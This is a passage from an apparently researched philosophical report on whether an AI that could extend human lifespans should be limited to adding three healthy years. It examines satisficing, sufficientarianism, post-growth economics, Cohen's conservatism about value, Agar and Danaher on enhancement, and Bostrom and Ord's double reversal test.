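Slater considers several ways to repair satisficing. One requires people to choose the best act among those that take roughly the same effort. But if a donor gives a little more under that rule, giving a little more again takes roughly the same effort, so she could end up facing the enormous demands that satisficing was supposed to remove. Another repair compares the extra good with the extra effort. Slater objects that this could excuse someone who hates Bob so much that she finds it agonising to walk to the sandbag instead of the gun. Chappell's view that malicious people must make whatever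 effort it takes to restrain themselves partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help with the child who has a cold.

The rule can also be too strict. Slater (2020), in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, objects that it requires anyone who goes beyond her duty to do so efficiently. If a man takes his mother out when he didn't have to, it seems harsh to say he does wrong by choosing his favourite restaurant when she would have enjoyed hers slightly more. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, denies that satisficing is any less demanding than maximising.

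### Who would bear the burden?

Even if Chappell can answer these objections, his view gives very little support to a cap on an AI. He accepts that an agent who can do what is best without effort has to do it. He imagines a man, Adam, who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions and must choose between saving his best friend and saving five strangers. Assuming that saving the five is morally best, Chappell thinks Adam has to save them, because he can't use ordinary human weakness as an excuse. An AI that feels no reluctance to continue past three years doesn't have that excuse either, so it would have to add all thirty. Other people bear the cost of the electricity and laboratory time it uses, and we have already counted that cost in deciding which outcome is best.

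Nobody knows whether an AI could find its work a burden. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays on the long-term future, counts the mistreatment of digital beings among the ways a prosperous civilisation could go badly wrong. If an AI can suffer from overwork, that is a reason to limit its workload but not the number of years a treatment may add, because a treatment that adds thirty years might take no more work to find than one that adds three.

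People can find help burdensome. Suppose a pill adds three years to a person's life, and a gruelling daily routine of exercise and injections adds another 27. It would be too much to demand that everyone follow the routine, and taxpayers might reasonably refuse to pay for it beyond some point. These are good reasons to let people decline, but they don't justify stopping someone who is willing to follow the routine at her own expense.

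The cap also imposes a burden. Chappell cites David Sobel's observation that giving to the global poor may hurt the rich, but the poor lose far more if the rich keep their money. Likewise, anyone who complains about the demands of a longer life should consider the people who would die at 76 because of the cap.

### "Need not" and "must not"

Neither the person with the free chocolate bars nor a bystander has to fetch one, but the bystander has no right to lock them away. Hurka says that a satisficing agent is permitted, but not required, to bring about the best outcome. A cap forbids the AI to bring it about, and that prohibition needs a further argument.

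The table shows the difference for an AI that can add up to thirty years to an average of 73.

| View | Least the AI must add | Most it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold of 76 years | 3 years | 30 years |
| Comparative threshold of 80 per cent | 24 years | 30 years |
| Chappell's view, if helping takes the AI no willpower | 30 years | 30 years |
| Three-year cap | Depends on what duty to help accompanies it | 3 years |

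Permission to stop helping is easy to confuse with a ban on further help because both can lead to the same result. If a company pays for research until it has a treatment that adds three years to people's lives and then stops, people gain the same three years they would under a cap. But the company has only declined to do more, and another laboratory can carry on. If a government orders every AI to stop at three years, it blocks a benefit that others are willing to provide. The company might defend stopping by saying it has done enough, but the government can't defend its order that way because nobody was asking it to do more.

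### A floor for everyone

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters most in distribution is that everyone has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made it prominent in the 1980s. Martha Nussbaum attributes a version of it to Aristotle, in which society should raise more people above a threshold of capability instead of doing more for those already above it. Hurka thinks this misreads Aristotle, who held that useful things have a limit but that more is always better for things good in themselves. It makes more sense to speak of having enough money, which is for buying other things, than of having enough health.

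Suppose 70 years of life is enough, and that people live to 55 on average in one country and 80 in another. A sufficientarian would want the AI to add fifteen years in the first country before doing anything for the second. A three-year cap would limit average lifespan in the first country to 58. The cap therefore fails the people who matter most on this view, and its defender would at least have to exempt everyone expected to live less than 70 years.

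In the second country, a sufficientarian objects to longer lives only if they take something from people below the floor. That could happen if both countries need the same scarce drug. If a factory can treat 100 million people a year and a billion are below the floor, everyone else should wait ten years. This is a strong reason for a temporary queue for the drug, but it doesn't apply to the discovery behind the drug, which both countries can use at once.

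Some sufficientarians add that once everyone has enough, it no longer matters how further benefits are distributed. But not caring who gets a fourth year is different from wanting nobody to have it, so even they have no reason to stop the benefits.

### When only some people can have more

A more common worry is that the rich will get thirty years and everyone else will get none. Bostrom and Ord discuss the same worry about cognitive enhancement, and ask whether it would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. This example is slightly unfair, because people may recoil from the injury whatever they think about equality. A fairer example is Bostrom and Ord's question of whether the world would be better if nobody had expensive AIDS treatments, given that not everybody can get them.

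Bostrom and Ord also point out that a government could allow a treatment and offer it affordably through public health care, which may be better than either banning it or merely allowing it. They would apply the reversal test to the amount of redistribution too.

A defender of the cap could answer that such programmes are often never set up, and that people who live to 103 would have thirty more years to accumulate property and political influence. This is a serious reason, and a sufficientarian could accept it if the result pushed others below the floor. But it supports a cap only while access remains unequal, and only if taxes and limits on political donations can't address the problem with fewer drawbacks.

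### Enough within planetary limits

A recent argument for limits comes from post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that advanced AI will be much more dangerous if the economy's goal is endless growth than if it is enough for everyone within planetary limits. They want AI to satisfice rather than optimise, meaning that it should meet several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pushing any single goal to an extreme.

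O'Neill and colleagues take the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" as their model. Its inner ring marks the social conditions everyone needs, such as health and education, and its outer ring marks the most environmental damage the planet can withstand. They propose legal caps on resource use, including limits on data centres' energy use and on computing itself. They expect efficiency gains alone to fail, because people tend to produce and consume more when production becomes more efficient.

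The idea of having enough passes the reversal test as a limit on resource use. Using too little leaves people without food or medicine, and using too much damages the climate and water supplies. Neither reason depends on how much people use now. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, so they are not defending the status quo.

It is much harder to derive a limit on healthy years from this. If the number of births stays the same, raising the average life from 73 to 103 years eventually increases the population by 41 per cent. To keep total resource use constant, each person would have to use 29 per cent less. With a three-year extension, the figure is about 4 per cent. Longer lives do increase the demand for resources, so a society that can't reduce consumption per person has a reason to worry about them, though it could also have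 fewer births or use cleaner energy. But if overshooting the planet's limits were a good enough reason to refuse a fourth year, it would seem to be a reason to refuse the first three as well.

O'Neill and colleagues come closest to proposing a ceiling on well-being when they discuss abundance. They warn that the unlimited pursuit of pleasure can leave people unable to enjoy anything, and recommend "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide democratically what is enough. But if abundance makes people miserable, limiting it improves their lives, so an AI trying to improve lives as much as possible would limit it too. A democratic vote would give a cap more legitimacy than a company's decision, but the voters would still need to justify choosing three years, especially to the minority who wanted more.

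### How much a good future could miss

MacAskill worries about the opposite mistake. He argues that a future without disasters could still fall far short of what is possible. In his example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it does, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. He says these numbers are close to his own views.

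In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, he describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war and very little suffering. This would be far better than anything a three-year cap allows, yet they think it could still miss most of the value within reach. They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors, so that one low factor greatly reduces the total. If a cap held a single factor to a tenth of its best level, the future could be at most a tenth as good as the best one.

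This is less damaging to the three-year cap than it first appears. One of their main reasons for thinking a common-sense utopia falls short is that it is too small, since a flourishing galaxy could contain billions of times as much value as a flourishing solar system. A person can reject that way of counting and still want to live to 103, or accept it and think the length of each life matters little. Many people will also find it hard to accept what their measure of value implies, which is that we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for such a gamble doesn't mean it would be right to take it.

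MacAskill also does not want an AI to pursue as much good as possible regardless of what is lost. He says people need not always maximise the good, and he thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like. For example, a civilisation that filled space with blissful machines would have succeeded brilliantly if only experience matters, but wasted nearly everything if knowledge and friendship matter too. He would therefore keep many options open and leave the major decisions to careful reflection.

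A post-growth economist and a reader persuaded by MacAskill would probably disagree about whether civilisation should spread to other stars. But both could let the AI add thirty years to people's lives, as long as each person used about 29 per cent less of the Earth's resources.

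## Reasons for a cap from preserving what people already value

A defender of the three-year cap could grant that thirty extra years would be safe, and even that a society of 103-year lives would be better than the present one. She may still object that such long lives would replace ways of living that people value now, such as one generation taking over from another. She would rather keep something good than exchange it for something better. If that preference is reasonable, some of what looks like status quo bias is not a mistake.

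### Cohen's conservatism about value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". His view, conservatism about value, holds that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate it with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material for an *Eve* that everybody agreed would be more beautiful, Cohen's view would give him a reason to refuse, because *David* matters as the particular statue it is as well as for its beauty. Other things matter because of their connection to somebody. A woman may keep her wedding dress when she could have a finer one, because she was married in it.

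As Pugh and colleagues explain, Cohen would accept replacing something valued with something sufficiently better, though he would still regret the loss, and he thought justice always came first. He also did not object to new things that leave the old ones in place. But he extended his case for preserving what we value to human nature. He would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, because he thought faults such as envy were part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

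Philosophers disagree about whether Cohen's examples support his principle. Philosophy, Etc. (2008), a philosophy blog, suggests that love distorts people's preferences in fortunate ways, but doubts that the distortion should be made into a principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants the best outcome can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as valuable, since *David* has five centuries of history that *Eve* would lack. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also finds that judgments about Cohen's own cases don't favour his view over ordinary views, but offers a new case that does, at least for people who share his attitude. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, attributes the reason to preserve things to people's attachments to them, which are painful to sever.

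The choice between these explanations affects the cap. An average lifespan of 73 years has little history, because the average was lower a generation ago. People may be attached to customs that fit a life of that length, but some are much more attached than others.

### Why both directions can be worse

Nebel uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. A person who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence can say that either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our ways of life. That would be a symmetry-breaking reason, because she is protecting those ways of life rather than the current level of intelligence itself.

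Suppose that, apart from any effect on things people already value, each year added to the average life improves things by 2 units and each year removed makes them worse by 2. Suppose also that a change of one year in either direction does 3 units of damage to things people already value. Adding a year then has a total effect of 2 − 3 = −1, and removing one has an effect of −2 − 3 = −5. Both are worse than no change, so the present life span is a local optimum. The optimum is at the present life span because the damage depends on how far a change moves away from it.

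Nebel calls this only a partial rescue because the reason to preserve may be too weak. If a one-year change did only 1 unit of damage, adding a year would still improve things by 1 unit overall. Cohen's principle also gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm. Nebel thinks these usually matter more than the good things bound up with them, such as the pyramids in the case of slavery in ancient Egypt. Death from disease at 73 is a harm, so the principle can protect customs that have grown up around it but not the early death itself. Nebel also warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it to rationalise a preference they already had.

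A modest cap faces a further difficulty because this peak is at the present life span, not three years above it. With 3 units of damage per year, the defender should refuse even the first extra year, while with 1 unit she should accept all thirty. To justify stopping at three, she needs the loss to start outweighing the gain after the third year. Like the steady risk in the earlier model, a steady loss could do this if each extra year is worth less than the one before. So could a loss that starts small and becomes severe after the third year. In either case, she has to say what people would be losing.

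After a generation with the three-year extension, people would have new customs to protect, and an extension of either two or four years might then be worse. But the same would be true of a thirty-year extension if they had started with that. Pugh and colleagues similarly argue that if Michelangelo had destroyed *David*, there would now be a reason to preserve *Eve*.

### Can a preference for the present be irrational?

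Nebel also considers subjective theories, which hold that our reasons for preferring one thing to another come from what we want and not from the things themselves. Their supporters usually still criticise preferences that are uninformed or arbitrary, but Nebel argues that neither criticism succeeds against status quo bias. Experimenters have found the bias even where people seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo, so better information would not always remove it. A theorist could require people to ignore which option is the status quo, but that would assume this fact is irrelevant, which is the question at issue.

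A preference for what already exists might seem as arbitrary as one Derek Parfit imagined. His character cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on another day. One might say this is arbitrary because "on a Tuesday" is an unnatural category to care about. Nebel replies that "existing now" is no more unnatural than "happening to me", and nobody thinks it irrational to care about that. He also imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. Nebel thinks the best explanation is that nothing about driving on the left makes it worth preferring for its own sake, and a subjective theory can't appeal to reasons of that kind.

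A woman might want to live to 76 because that is close to what she knows, while her neighbour wants to reach 103. If Nebel is right, someone who holds a subjective theory can't call either of them irrational, so the theory gives the woman no argument for imposing her limit on her neighbour.

Her preference may also be a case of sour grapes, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. Nebel accepts that adapting in this way can be good for people, but he denies that it makes what they settle for any better. It was sensible to accept death in one's seventies when nobody could prevent it, but that acceptance is poor evidence that 76 years are enough once an AI can offer more.

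### What would survive three years but not thirty?

Preserving relationships is an unpromising reason for the cap. Pugh and colleagues imagine Edward, whose father died at 72, regretting how much he had left undone. Edward takes drugs that stop ageing and give him thirty more years, the same gain that the three-year cap forbids. They argue that he is conserving something valuable, because he would otherwise have lost his memory and hearing to ageing and everything else to death. Thirty more years would also give couples and friends longer together. Cohen's principle even seems to count against the cap here, since Pugh and colleagues read it as favouring longer lives for existing people over replacing them with a new generation.

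The defender might reply that the present life span is itself valuable. Pugh and colleagues answer that the average life span rose dramatically during the last century. If the existing life span deserved protection just because it existed, that rise would have been in some way regrettable, yet nobody treats this as a reason against the medicine that produced the rise.

Traditions are a better answer. Suppose a family farm passes to a daughter when her mother dies, and the mother was 30 when the daughter was born. If everyone lives to 73, the daughter inherits at 43. If everyone lives to 76, she inherits at 46, which hardly changes the custom. If everyone lives to 103, she has to wait until she is 73. She still has thirty years left in each case, but in the last she has spent her forties, fifties and sixties working on somebody else's farm. The custom, at least in its present form, survives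 three extra years of life but not thirty. This doesn't show that the damage begins in the fourth year, and the family could save most of the custom if the mother retired and handed over the farm while she was alive.

That solution resembles what Pugh and colleagues call organic change. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it was, though not exactly as it was. Adding plumbing and electric light wouldn't harm the college's identity, but a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a change is organic when it respects people's shared history with a thing, and admit that the idea is hard to define. Speed doesn't determine whether a change is organic, since builders could put up the glass tower very slowly and an electrician could wire the college unobtrusively within a week. Size doesn't determine it either, so a defender of a cap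 can't assume that a small improvement respects existing value and a large one doesn't.

Cohen's principle also concerns replacement, and an improvement need not replace anything. Pugh and colleagues contrast an adulterer, who replaces his spouse, with Charles, whose pathological envy is straining his marriage. Charles takes a drug to reduce the envy, changing himself to keep something he values.

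### Agar's case for moderate enhancement

Nicholas Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) gives the fullest defence of preferring modest improvements to large ones. John Danaher's post *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the book's main distinction. An ability can bring a person external goods, such as prize money from chess, and internal goods, which she finds only in the activity itself, such as the experience of planning an endgame. On what Agar calls the objective ideal, more ability is always better for her, though perhaps with diminishing returns. A defender of a cap needs a downturn like the one in his anthropocentric ideal, on which a very large increase can destroy internal goods and leave her worse off. For example, an extra 500 IQ points might make her life worse even though an extra 100 might improve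 it.

Agar thinks we value feats less when we can't accurately imagine performing them, and his examples come mostly from sport and games. In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Danaher describes Agar's comparison of two marathons. In 2008 Haile Gebrselassie won in Berlin in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, and ordinary runners could imagine something of what that was like. If runners replaced their red blood cells with tiny robots that let them sprint for 15 minutes or more, they would need a much longer race, perhaps of 262 miles, and Agar expects we would care less about it. Similarly, chess fans can follow Garry Kasparov's reasoning, but nobody can imagine examining 200 million positions a second, as the computer Deep Blue did when it beat him.

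Danaher objects that this explains what interests people, which may differ from what is good for them. He also finds the superhuman marathon easy to imagine, since he can picture running fast and running for a long time and only has to combine the two. Agar accepts that enhanced people might discover new goods, as children do when they grow up.

The argument is even weaker for length of life. Danaher points out that a very long life seems easy to imagine because it is a longer version of our own. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Agar's separate arguments against radical life extension. He doubts that human memory could sustain a person's identity for two hundred years or more, and he expects people with centuries ahead of them to give up fast cars and exotic travel as too dangerous. The reviewer replies that enhancement might strengthen memory too, and that many young people already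 risk losing most of their lives for excitement. Even if Agar is right, his worry about memory begins at around two hundred years, so it gives no reason to stop at 76.

Agar's limit also applies to changing people, not to what machines may do for them. Supporters of radical enhancement argue that much smarter scientists would find more cures. According to *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Agar answers that machines and AI can provide external goods such as cures, and are more likely to succeed because nobody has to fit them into a human body. His case for moderate enhancement therefore relies on AI help instead of limiting it.

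### Work, difficulty and purpose

Danaher fears the arrangement that Agar recommends. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, he starts from Cohen's principle and argues that automation threatens three things people value. Workers may lose jobs in which they have gained mastery and status. Citizens may become subject to decisions by algorithms they can't understand. And if software and robots do everything for people, a person's efforts may no longer be connected closely enough to the results for her to count them as achievements.

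One of Danaher's examples is a surgeon whose hospital replaces her with a more precise robot. Patients may do better, but she loses work that gave her life meaning. The hospital could have invested in drugs that steadied her hands and reduced her fatigue, which might have improved results while keeping her job worth doing. Danaher concludes that people who want to preserve present values should prioritize enhancing humans. He accepts that resisting every new technology might protect more of those values, but doubts that anyone could. Biomedical enhancement may also progress too slowly to keep up with automation. He thinks this makes developing it more urgent, though that follows only if the effort has a reasonable chance of success.

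If Danaher is right, what people value now is a reason for more of one kind of AI help and less of another. An AI that designs a drug for surgeons helps preserve their work, while an AI that performs the operations helps end it. A single cap on how much good AI may do would restrict both.

Bostrom takes the worry about achievement further in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do everything that needs doing. People would not need to work for money, and many of their other activities would also lose their practical point. Nobody would have to exercise to stay fit, for example, if a pill had the same effect. Bostrom considers several remedies. People could set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, and some purposes would still require their own effort, such as honouring a friend or keeping up a tradition.

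Anyone who wants a cap for this reason can apply the reversal test by asking whether people would have more purpose if AI did less for them than it does today, or if they had to wash their clothes by hand again. Someone who answers no needs to explain why the present mix of difficulty and convenience is about right. They may have a good answer, since a task can be too hard to attempt or too easy to be worthwhile, but the right difficulty will vary with the person and the task.

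The worry has little to do with extra healthy years. An AI can take away the point of someone's work or leave it alone, whether she lives to 73 or 103. The extra time might even let her attempt something that nobody could finish in a shorter life.

### Would she still be the same person?

On person-affecting views, we should benefit people who exist or will exist regardless of what we do, but we have no general moral reason to create new people on the grounds that their lives would be very good. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that such views could count against very large enhancements. If a treatment changed a woman so much that she became a different person, it might be bad for the original woman. A moderate change would avoid this problem.

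Bostrom and Ord compare such changes with growing up. Children become very different psychologically as their minds develop, but nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. Bostrom and Ord suggest that adults might also benefit from continuing to grow, even if they eventually became rather different kinds of people.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a small child has few settled projects to lose, whereas an adult may have a marriage and a life's work. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Pugh and colleagues discuss, argues that someone with a good life has reason to prefer it to a better one that is "too thoroughly different" in its projects and friendships. An adult who acquired new loves and ambitions overnight would have more reason to complain than a child who acquired them over twenty years.

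Extra years of life don't normally cause such a sudden break. A woman who lives from 76 to 103 changes gradually, as she did between 46 and 73. Even if she had become someone else by 103, the cap would have ended her life at 76, which is surely worse for her than changing slowly. The person-affecting argument supports caution about sudden and drastic changes to people's minds, but if anything it counts against a low cap on lifespan.

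### One limit for everyone or a choice for each person

Many of these reasons concern what is good for one person, who can act on them without a general cap. Someone attached to the pattern of a 76-year life can decline the treatment. Pugh and colleagues observe that people who value their own features have an objection to forced enhancement, while most supporters of enhancement only want people to be free to choose it. Danaher notes that Agar's distinction between the two ideals also concerns what is good for the individual, not what anyone should permit.

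Cohen also seems to have had a collective reason in mind, based on the history all human beings share. Pugh and colleagues find this reason hard to make precise, but think it has some force against extreme changes, such as altering humanity so that all newborns are female. Living to 103 is not such an extreme change, since some people already do.

People can also protect an activity by setting rules for its participants. Chess organisers forbid players from consulting a computer, and a marathon could exclude runners with robots in their blood. The contest stays difficult, and everyone else can still use the technology.

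The case for a general cap is stronger when people can't protect something by choosing separately. Suppose everyone values thirty extra years of life at 10 units and an old custom at 15, and the custom will survive only if nearly everyone keeps to a shorter life. One person's decision makes almost no difference to the custom, so everyone has a reason to take the extra years. If they all do, each gains 10 and loses 15, and they would all have preferred a cap. But if the custom were worth only 5 to them, a cap would make everyone worse off. People who valued the custom differently would disagree about the cap, and those who cared little for it would give up years of life to preserve it for others. Given how long people in Hornsey and colleagues' surveys wanted to live if they could stay young, few customs seem likely to be worth thirty years to most people.

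Being needed is another thing that a person can't secure alone. Danaher's surgeon may refuse to use a robot, but she can't make patients choose her if the robot is safer. A rule against robotic surgery would preserve her role but leave patients with the less safe option. Rules like this would be easier to defend for work where people want humans involved, such as a jury's verdict, than for surgery, where patients mainly want to recover.

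One person's enhancement might also threaten other people's rights. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Agar's fear that radical cognitive enhancement would create "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ours. Rescuers who could save only one individual from a fire might then have to choose a post-person over one of us, as they now choose a person over a cat. The reviewer finds this speculative and suggests that such beings might treat us better than we treat animals. If Agar is right, letting each person choose would not protect those who declined enhancement, which is a reason for a general limit. This reason applies to enhancing minds far beyond the human range, not to adding healthy years.

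One weakness of individual choice is that a large enough change may alter the values by which a person later judges it. Blackford thinks it plausible that we can only choose by the values we have now, and sees this as some reason to proceed in small steps. A treatment that people renewed every year would suit that approach. A woman could take three years, see how she liked living to 76, and then decide whether to take another, whereas a permanent cap would make that decision for her.

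## Running the double reversal test

A person who has heard all the reasons for and against a cap may still not know how to weigh them. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly for this problem. The person instead makes a single overall judgment, by imagining that people reached the higher level by another route and considering whether anyone would want to bring them back down.

### The poisoned water supply

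In Bostrom and Ord's story, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to make up for the damage. Bostrom and Ord think it is obvious that people should take the therapy.

Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. Since the therapy is permanent, people will slowly become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. To prevent this, the authorities would have to add more poison to the water or give everyone minor brain surgery, which Bostrom and Ord call absurd. Treated people drinking clean water end up as they would have if they had taken the therapy without any poisoning. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to leave them that way, it would also have been good to give them the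 therapy had there been no poisoning.

The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the current level of intelligence and the course events take without intervention. People intervene to keep intelligence at its current level when the poison arrives, but they prefer not to intervene when it leaves, even though keeping that level would take another intervention. Someone who believed the current level was best would want to intervene both times.

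The simple reversal test only requires people to give a reason, but the double test goes further. If people would use the therapy and would not undo it, there is what Bostrom and Ord call a "strong prima facie case" for using it even without the poison, unless they can find a relevant difference between the two situations.

### An infection and a cap of 72 years

Suppose people now have 70 healthy years on average, and a cap forbids AI from raising the average above 72. A new infection would cut it to 60. An AI designs a therapy that permanently adds ten healthy years, which keeps the average at 70. Years later the infection dies out, and the average rises to 80. Undoing the therapy would return it to 70 and comply with the cap. Bostrom and Ord sketch a similar case about health, in which people could also keep healthy life from getting longer by smoking heavily or eating badly.

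This cap has to limit outcomes. If it instead let AI add at most two years to what the average would be without AI, the therapy could restore the average only to 62. A defender who accepted that loss would refuse the full therapy during the infection, so the double test could not proceed.

Another defender might use the therapy during the infection and undo it afterwards. She is consistent, because she thinks 80 healthy years are too many however people get them. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer for height, which they would prefer not to change. If people had taken growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, and the cause then disappeared, there might be good reason to stop taking it. But giving up ten healthy years is a far greater sacrifice than giving up a few inches, and it looks much like the pointless prevention of a good outcome that Ben Bradley objected to.

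Most people would probably use the therapy and keep it. They would then be content with a society in which everyone has had the therapy, nobody has the infection and healthy life averages 80 years. An AI could produce the same society today by giving everyone the therapy. Anyone who wants to keep the cap has to explain why it matters that there was once an infection.

### Costs that the test is meant to absorb

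Many reasons for a cap don't explain this, because they apply equally to both routes. If pensions can't support people who stay healthy until 80, they can't support them after an infection either. A daughter waiting to inherit the family farm would wait equally long. The long-run effects on society are just as hard to predict either way. If living so long would turn people into someone else, which could be bad for them on a person-affecting view, it would do so by either route.

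If these drawbacks made 80 years worse than 70, they would be reasons to undo the therapy once the infection had gone. Bostrom and Ord therefore say that someone who judges that undoing the therapy would be bad, all things considered, has already taken account of transition costs, risk, evolutionary adaptation and person-affecting reasons. She doesn't have to estimate each one separately.

Bostrom and Ord consider two possible differences between the routes. The first is that people might have got used to the therapy during the emergency, and so find its later effects less disturbing. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this would matter much, and find it utterly implausible as a sufficient reason to oppose enhancement. The second is that using the therapy on healthy people might set a precedent for further enhancement. They reply that a critic would need to show that this is much more likely to happen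 after healthy people use the therapy than after an infection, and that further enhancement would be bad.

Philosophers have paid much less attention to the double test than to the simple one. In 2016, Clarke called the double test rather complicated and knew of no philosopher who had applied it in a published article or book.

### When the danger lies in the attempt

Bostrom and Ord stipulate that the therapy is safe. If it is dangerous, the test has a gap, because people face the therapy's risk only once. The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

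Suppose the value of a life is the natural logarithm of its total healthy years, so each extra year again adds less value than the last. Suppose also that using the therapy carries a one-off risk penalty of 0.14, which is about as bad as a one-in-five chance that it will halve everyone's healthy years.

| Decision | Change in value | Risk cost still to come | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the therapy to prevent a fall from 70 to 60 | +0.154 | 0.14 | +0.014 |
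| Use the therapy to rise from 70 to 80, with no infection | +0.134 | 0.14 | −0.006 |
| Undo the therapy after the infection, falling from 80 to 70 | −0.134 | None | −0.134 |

A person with these values should use the therapy during the infection and keep it afterwards, but refuse it if there is no infection. The double reversal test gives a strong case that her refusal is wrong. Yet she has used the same formula throughout, which gives no special weight to 70 years. The therapy is worth more during the infection because it replaces years that people need more, and nobody would undo it later because that would lose the benefit without reversing the risk already taken.

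The gap doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may accept a high chance of dying in surgery because the disease will otherwise kill them soon. In his simplest model, an attempt is worthwhile if it increases life expectancy. Suppose the therapy kills a proportion x of people at the start of their lives and works for everyone else. During the infection, the therapy is worthwhile if (1 − x) × 70 is more than 60, so x must be below 14.3 per cent. Without the infection, (1 − x) × 80 must be more than 70, so x must be below 12.5 per cent. A 13 per cent risk is therefore worth taking only during the infection, even though every year of life counts the same.

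In the logarithmic example, this defence of a cap works only if the expected loss from the risk falls within a narrow range, from 0.134 to 0.154. A one-in-a-hundred chance of halving everyone's healthy years gives an expected loss of only about 0.007, so people should then take the therapy whether or not there is an infection. The range is even narrower for smaller changes. If the infection took two years off the average and the therapy restored them, the range would be 0.0282 to 0.0290. If each changed the average by 30 years, it would be 0.357 to 0.560. For small changes, then, a one-off risk is very unlikely to explain why someone gives different answers with and without the infection.

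### Weidemann's criticism

The philosopher Christian Weidemann objects to the double test in *Size Matters* (Ach and Weidemann, 2009), a collection on the ethics of nanotechnology. He accepts that the test is sometimes useful, but thinks it can confuse the issue. For many enhancements, the practical question may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs, and the double test replaces that question with one about an imaginary disaster.

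Transition costs widen the gap. Suppose that reorganising pensions and careers costs 0.05 whenever healthy life rises or falls by ten years. During the infection, the therapy prevents this cost as well as the fall, so its benefit is 0.204. Without an infection, the therapy causes the reorganisation, so its benefit is only 0.084. Once the infection has gone, keeping the therapy is also worth 0.084, so there is still no reason to undo it. A person can now make all three judgments consistently if the risk cost is between 0.084 and 0.204, a range nearly six times as wide as before.

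If the therapy were safe, the same transition costs would not justify refusing it, because 0.084 is still a gain. Bostrom and Ord are therefore right that the double test can account for transition costs when the routes do not otherwise differ. Weidemann's complaint is stronger when the therapy is also risky, because then someone has to estimate the costs.

### Which caps survive

Bostrom, describing earlier work on when to develop AI, distinguishes the one-off "transition" risk of a change from the "state" risk that builds up for as long as a situation lasts. The gap in the double test protects only caps that rest on transition risk. Suppose a designer fears that an AI searching hard enough to find a ten-year therapy could do something catastrophic. She can forbid the search in normal times, allow it during a deadly epidemic and keep whatever it finds. Like any cap based on risk, hers should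 lapse once the danger has gone, so it gives her no reason to refuse a therapy that the AI can already provide safely.

The gap doesn't help to defend a cap that is based on the level people reach. Someone who thinks that people would grow bored after 72 healthy years, or that 72 is all anyone needs, is objecting to life at 80, and that objection is just as strong after the infection has gone. The same is true of someone who expects a society of long-lived people to become steadily more dangerous, because that danger continues for as long as the therapy works. If these objections justify the cap, they also seem to be reasons to undo the therapy.

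People don't always know which kind of reason they have, but a question about children can help them find out. The therapy in the poisoned-water story is somatic, so it changes the patient's body but doesn't pass to her children. If the AI's therapy is also somatic, children born after the infection has gone will have only 70 healthy years unless they are treated too. If every treatment carries the same danger, a defender who relies on risk should let the parents keep their extra years but refuse the therapy for the children. If instead the feared danger was a hidden design flaw, and decades of use have shown that there isn't one, the children can have the therapy safely. A defender who still refuses it for them must have a reason other than risk.

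### Doing, allowing and the cost of undoing

A person might think 80 healthy years are worse than 70 and still leave the therapy in place, because undoing it could require a dangerous operation. In *Reversal Costs*, Mielniczuk and Pi (2016) use that term for the costs of undoing a decision, and argue that they play a part in all decision-making. If 80 years were worse than 70 by 0.02 and the reversal cost were 0.05, she should leave the therapy in place, but she should not have given it to people if there had been no infection. Bostrom and Ord similarly say that in the real world, the medical risks and costs of stopping people from growing taller would surely outweigh any inconvenience of their being taller.

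She may also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Undoing the therapy would take ten healthy years from people who already have them, whereas withholding it from healthy people would only fail to give them ten more. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that this distinction could matter. If she refuses on principle to shorten lives, her refusal doesn't show that she thinks the longer lives are better. Omission bias could also lead her to refuse.

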